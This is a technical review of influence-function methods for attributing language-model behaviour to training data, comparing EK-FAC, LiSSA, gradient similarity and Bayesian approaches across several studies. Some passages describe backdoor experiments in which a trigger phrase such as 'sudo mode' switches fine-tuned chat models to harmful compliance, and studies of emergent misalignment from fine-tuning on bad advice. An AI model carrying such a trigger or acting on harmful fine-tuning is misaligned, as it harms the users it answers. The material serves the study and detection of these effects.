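Influence scores can be judged by whether they match the quantity they approximate, predict the result of retraining, or rank the relevant training examples at the top. Preconditioned scores closely match the quantity they approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), but that test favours them by construction. Retraining experiments on small networks also support them. The evidence on language models is mixed. Curvature usually improves the ranking, but many top-ranked texts lack the property the query depends on, and a keyword search sometimes finds more relevant texts.

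### Agreement with the PBRF

Retraining required too much computation, so Grosse and colleagues compared influence scores with the PBRF, the parameters reached by fitting one example more closely while staying near the trained model. They drew 500 training examples at random and correlated each method's scores with the PBRF's effect on the measurement. They could optimise the PBRF's objective until it converged for the small models, which were fully connected networks for regression, digits and clothing images, and a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 photographs. For a language model with 810 million parameters, they used five queries and approximated the PBRF with many training steps.

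On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA both correlated more strongly with the PBRF than the gradient dot product did. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA and was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. In the language model, the sequences EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the query, while the dot product's top sequences had no noticeable connection to it.

The PBRF's exact derivative is −(G + λI)⁻¹g, so testing against the PBRF favors methods that approximate this inverse over methods that omit it. In the two-parameter bowl, example A had three times the effect of example B after a single training step, as the dot product predicts. The PBRF would still rank B far above A, because it depends on the curvature and the damping but not on the length of training. A comparison with the PBRF would therefore count the dot product's correct ranking as an error.

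EK-FAC omits curvature between layers, and its eigenvectors are misaligned. The test still shows that these flaws did not make it worse than using no curvature at all, as they could have. EK-FAC's tie with LiSSA is harder to interpret, because LiSSA may not have converged in flat directions.

The scores also suggest that most outputs don't come from just a handful of texts. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of scanned sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. A score of 1 means that a second copy of the sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by about 1. In the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence scored that high for any of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted. Even a perfect list of the ten most influential texts would explain only a small part of the output for queries like these.

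### Solver error and noisy retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi called influence scores fragile. One reply is that the scores estimate the PBRF. Two other possible replies are that errors in the inverse or noise in the retrained models made the scores look fragile.

Bae and colleagues found that errors in computing the inverse Hessian explained little of the disagreement between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining. These errors matter more for the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which ASTRA raised by correcting them.

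The results on the concrete-strength data suggest that noise is the better explanation for what leave-one-out tests show. Noise also affects the LDS. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* reports an LDS experiment on a ResNet-9, repeated five times from start to finish with new seeds. EK-FAC, the dot product and the paper's own method had similar scores within each repetition, but the scores varied substantially between repetitions. The paper concludes that either the LDS is unreliable or influence scores do not capture the true effect of single examples. Shared noise would also produce this pattern, because all the methods in a repetition are tested against the same retrained networks.

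The defence from noise also limits what the scores can show. If a new seed changes an output more than removing the example does, an accurate score predicts an average over many possible training runs, but not how the model under investigation would have turned out without the example.

### Failures on fine-tuned language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, then checked how often the top-ranked training example belonged to the group that should have taught the model its answer. In one task, the group was 20 harmful examples mixed with benign ones. In another, it was the examples with the same emotion, grammatical transformation or type of arithmetic as the query. In the third,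 it was the examples containing the same trigger phrase as the query, such as "sudo mode", which switches on harmful behaviour.

The table gives the percentages for Llama 2. The last column is for a method that uses no gradients and compares the model's internal activations on the two texts.

| Task | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
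| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Grammatical transformations | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| One trigger phrase | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Five trigger phrases | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

The test with harmful examples is the most convincing, because fine-tuning confirmed which examples were responsible. Llama 2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after training on benign data alone, and with about 90% after training on a mixture of benign and harmful data. But when harmful examples were scarce, the gradient methods almost never ranked a harmful example first. For a request about insider trading, the dot product and LiSSA both ranked an explanation of linear regression first.

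In the other tasks, Li and colleagues assumed that the most influential examples are those in the same category, which favours any measure of similarity. They partly checked this assumption by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. On emotions and grammar, the examples chosen by activation similarity produced better models, but on arithmetic all the selections worked about equally well.

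Li and colleagues give three explanations for the failures. The first is that a damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity when the Hessian has low rank, so preconditioning does nothing. In their supporting theorem, the difference between (H + λI)⁻¹ and I/λ is about ‖H‖/λ², where ‖H‖ is the largest eigenvalue. But this is small compared with 1/λ only if λ is much larger than ‖H‖, which low rank does not ensure. With an eigenvalue of 100 and λ = 0.1, the inverse multiplies that direction by about 0.01, whereas I/λ multiplies it by 10. Low rank does mean that the inverse equals I/λ in most directions, but the training gradients lie in the few directions with curvature, at least when the matrix is G computed from the same examples.

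The near-identical results of LiSSA and the dot product must therefore have another cause. Heavy damping would produce them, as would stopping the solve before it converged. In any case, DataInf can correct for little more than one steep direction per block. The experiments are good evidence against using dot products, LiSSA or DataInf to estimate influence in LoRA fine-tuning, but they did not include EK-FAC.

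The second explanation is that fine-tuning has no clear point of convergence at which to compute the scores. In tests on successive checkpoints, the accuracy of DataInf and of the dot product rose and fell together, while activation similarity remained accurate. This fits the view that the gradients caused the instability.

The third explanation, which Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental, is that changes in the parameters do not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 whether the data was benign or harmful, but its compliance with harmful requests changed by 0.24 percentage points with the benign data and 90.71 with the harmful data. This is a weak objection to influence scores, which do not use the distance moved. They multiply the movement by the query gradient, so two movements of equal length can have very different predicted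 effects. If the query gradient is (1, 0), the predicted change in the measurement is 0.13 for a movement of (0.13, 0) and zero for a movement of (0, 0.13).

### Training with and without a grammatical construction

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues at the IT University of Copenhagen reported a more controlled test of relevance. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a chosen property. Both models started from the same initial weights but saw the data in different orders. The researchers counted a query only if the full model preferred a correct sentence to an incorrect one and the filtered model did not. In those cases the removed sentences, as a group, had plausibly taught the full model the difference, and the researchers tested whether influence scores would find them.

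The properties were four grammatical phenomena:

- quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars")
- reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself")
- word order after question words ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?")
- negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore")

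The models used the GPT-2 design, had up to 356 million parameters, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Filtering worked better for some phenomena than others. At 5.6 billion tokens, it lowered accuracy from 75% to 50% on reflexives, but only from 98% to 91% on quantifiers.

Each method ranked 5 million training sentences by contrast, which is a sentence's score for the correct version minus its score for the incorrect one. In a hypothetical example, a training sentence that scores 0.40 for "himself" and 0.39 for "herself" has a contrast of 0.01, because it supports both versions almost equally. One that scores 0.30 and 0.05 has a contrast of 0.25 and ranks higher. All the influence methods compressed each layer's gradient to 64 × 64 numbers and divided it by its length after preconditioning, so gradient similarity here means cosine similarity.

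The table gives the percentage of the top ten sentences that contained the property, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Phenomenon | Queries | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Question word order | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Reflexive pronouns | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

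K-FAC did best in all four comparisons. TrackStar, which uses a compressed empirical Fisher, beat gradient similarity in three but did much worse in the fourth, on question word order. Preconditioning with a poor curvature matrix can therefore give worse results than using gradient similarity without preconditioning.

The keyword search BM25 found the right sentences for reflexives every time. It matched K-FAC on question word order and did worse than K-FAC on the other two phenomena. Its perfect result on reflexives is weak evidence about attribution, because the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in the pronoun. BM25 therefore only has to search for words like "himself", which the researchers had also used to decide which sentences contained a reflexive. For polarity items, as in "I'm not playing anymore", the differing word is "not", which also appears in many sentences without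 a polarity item.

The contrast requires a matched wrong answer, which an investigator seldom has. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for quantifiers and question word order, but much worse results for reflexives and polarity items.

### Results for facts

For facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned both entities, and sentences that mentioned only one unless that entity was very common. They used the 5.6-billion-token model and one trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. But at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities, and at most 26% for the Wikipedia model. BM25 did worse when it used the contrast, because the contrast kept only the answer's name. It improved substantially when it ranked by the correct sentence alone.

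These percentages are low but far above chance, since the sentences removed for all the facts together made up 0.61% of the first corpus and 1.2% of Wikipedia. The facts may also have had other sources, since removing these sentences lowered the share of facts the models knew only from 18.8% to 15.1% in the first corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% in Wikipedia.

Of K-FAC's top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only one of the two entities. Some of these may have real influence, since a model can produce a common answer without having learned the relation. Others look like side effects of the method. About 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as a place name followed by a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to dividing by gradient length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. Grosse and colleagues found that influence falls almost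 to zero when key phrases appear in the opposite order, so some sentences that mention both entities may also have little influence on the query.

### What the relevance test can and cannot detect

A sentence without the property may still deserve a high rank. When K-FAC ranked sentences for grammar, most of the top-ranked ones that lacked the property had a related construction. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to match "himself" to "boy". The test doesn't show whether these related sentences helped, because the researchers removed only sentences with the property before retraining.

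A sentence with the property may also rank highly only because it resembles the query. To check this, Sindlinger and colleagues compared queries that depended on the removed sentences with queries that did not. The share of top-ranked sentences with the property was almost always higher for the dependent queries, as expected if the scores reflect what the model learned. The gap was small for reflexives and question word order, so similarity could explain much of the success there.

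The labels add further error. In a hand-checked sample of 100 sentences, the filter identified the relevant question word order with 62% precision and 62% recall. The study also used one seed per model, so small differences between methods are unreliable, especially for polarity items, which had only 33 queries.

### Why the eigenvalue correction made little difference

K-FAC's lead over gradient similarity agrees with the small-network evidence that curvature helps, but the two sets of results seem to conflict on the eigenvalue correction. Dropping it lowered the LDS in Hong and colleagues' digit classifiers. When Sindlinger and colleagues preconditioned the full gradients and then compressed them, precision averaged over the four grammatical phenomena was 56.1% with the correction (EK-FAC) and 55.9% without it (K-FAC), too small a gain to justify an extra pass over the data. Their main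 tests used a faster version that combines preconditioning and compression. It cannot include the correction, and its precision averaged 54.1%.

Part of the difference comes from what the tests measure. Precision counts all sentences with the property equally, so their order does not matter. Storing low-rank query gradients instead of random projections changed that order a lot, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.75, but precision stayed within 6 percentage points of the best version. The LDS sums the scores of all the examples in a subset, so such a change would be more likely to affect it.

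This cannot be the whole explanation, because the EK-FAC and K-FAC rankings had a correlation of at least 0.97. Damping, which Hong and colleagues did not use, probably contributed. Sentence length may matter too, because K-FAC's error from treating tokens as independent can grow with the number of tokens. Sentences in the main corpus averaged 39 tokens, compared with 512 in the passages Grosse and colleagues used, so EK-FAC had less to correct. Dividing by gradient length also removes differences in overall size between examples, including any that come from wrong eigenvalues.

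On longer passages, with lighter damping or when the goal is to predict retraining, the correction could therefore still be worthwhile.

### Replacing the inverse with sampling

The Bayesian influence function avoids choosing an approximate inverse. It imagines that the parameters are random and that the probability of θ is proportional to exp(−Σᵢ βᵢLᵢ(θ)), where Lᵢ is the loss on training example i and βᵢ is its weight, normally 1. Parameters with low loss are then the most likely. If m is the measurement, differentiating its average with respect to βᵢ gives

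dE[m]/dβᵢ = −(E[mLᵢ] − E[m]E[Lᵢ]) = −Cov(m, Lᵢ).

Removing the example lowers its weight, so the score with a plus sign is the covariance between the example's loss and the measurement. An example is influential if the two tend to vary together as the parameters change.

The two-parameter bowl shows why this replaces the inverse. If the total loss is ½(100a² + b²), the parameters follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 0.01 along a, the steep direction, and 1 along b, the flat one. With q = (1, 1), the measurement varies as a + b, the loss on A as 3a and the loss on B as b. The measurement's covariance with the loss is therefore 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 for A and 1 for B, which equal the preconditioned scores.

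For a real network, one adds a penalty (γ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² that keeps the samples near the trained parameters θˢ. In the Gaussian approximation, γ plays the same role as the damping λ. The sampler takes gradient steps on small batches and adds random noise to each step. At each draw, one runs the network on every query and every candidate training example and records the losses. The method works for any architecture and includes higher-order effects that a product of gradients leaves out, such as those from the curvature of the two losses.

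*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* compares its method with EK-FAC on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. The two had similar LDS values. The Bayesian method was slightly ahead on small datasets and slightly behind, within the margin of error, on larger ones. Both did better than the dot product and TRAK, although TRAK used only one trained model instead of its usual average over several. EK-FAC was about five times as fast as the Bayesian method.

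The Bayesian method did worse on a language model. The experimenters fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, on Wikipedia text and retrained it on 100 random halves of the data. The LDS was 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for the dot product and 0.110 for the Bayesian method, even after a wide search for good settings. The paper attributes the low score to difficulties with sampling. The sampler removes the bias of a Kronecker-factored matrix but introduces other errors, and its results depended heavily on the step size, γ and a temperature setting. EK-FAC's lead over the dot product was small compared with the standard deviations, which were above 0.1.

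The Bayesian method needs no fitting, so it can be much faster when there are few texts to score. With 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters. EK-FAC spent most of its time fitting its matrices on a sample of a million texts. The comparison measured only speed, because retraining those models would have taken too much compute.

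The Bayesian method loses this advantage in a large search. Scoring a million sequences with the same 2,000 draws takes 2 billion forward passes. EK-FAC needs a million gradients, each taking about as much computation as three forward passes, so the Bayesian method would take roughly 700 times as much computation, not counting the computation needed to fit EK-FAC. The Bayesian method is better suited to scoring a short list of candidates, or to finding which tokens in one text influence which tokens in another, because it calculates the influence for all token pairs at once.

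### When gradient similarity is good enough

A model fine-tuned on bad advice in one narrow field can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to find which training examples contribute most to this effect. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with LoRA on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and repeated the experiment with advice on cars and education. The measurement combined the model's answers to 44 test questions, weighting each answer according to how harmful another language model judged it to be. Harmful and harmless answers to the same question got weights of opposite sign, so features common to both, such as writing in English, largely cancelled out.

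They then tested the scores by removing data and retraining, with 12 seeds for each condition. The model trained on all the career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time.

| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random selection | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Least harmful, according to the WildGuard safety classifier | About 47% |

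Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference. When Paulo and colleagues ranked the data by influence score and trained a separate model on each tenth, misalignment generally rose with predicted influence, including in the middle of the ranking. Compared with training on a random tenth, the misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points lower for the lowest tenth and about 20 points higher for the highest.

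Another experiment measured relevance and influence separately. In a dataset that was half good and half bad advice, WildGuard distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.9998 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). EK-FAC's AUC was 0.917, yet filtering by its scores changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard's. A method can therefore score worse on a test of whether its top examples have the expected label and still be as good at choosing which examples to remove.

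EK-FAC separated the most and least influential examples slightly better than gradient cosine similarity. For ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families, Paulo and colleagues used only cosine similarity because it was much faster and largely agreed with EK-FAC. This was reasonable for their purpose. Each model needs its own EK-FAC fit, and a search over only 5,900 examples hardly justifies that computation. Removing a fifth of the data also requires only a rough ranking, because the order of examples within the removed group doesn't matter.

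Their success contrasts with the failure of dot products in Li and colleagues' experiments, which also used 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned with LoRA. Cosine similarity prevents a few examples with very large gradients from topping every list, and contrasting harmful with harmless answers removes much that is irrelevant to the behaviour. Either difference could matter as much as the choice of curvature matrix, but no experiment has separated their effects.

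The scores also depended on the model. Two OLMo runs with different seeds gave scores with a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice on cars and sometimes negative for the other two datasets. Scores from Qwen or Llama models were generally less effective than OLMo's own for filtering OLMo's data. Scores that measured only how harmful a text is should have transferred better. Paulo and colleagues could not find out what made some examples more influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by those traits changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence.
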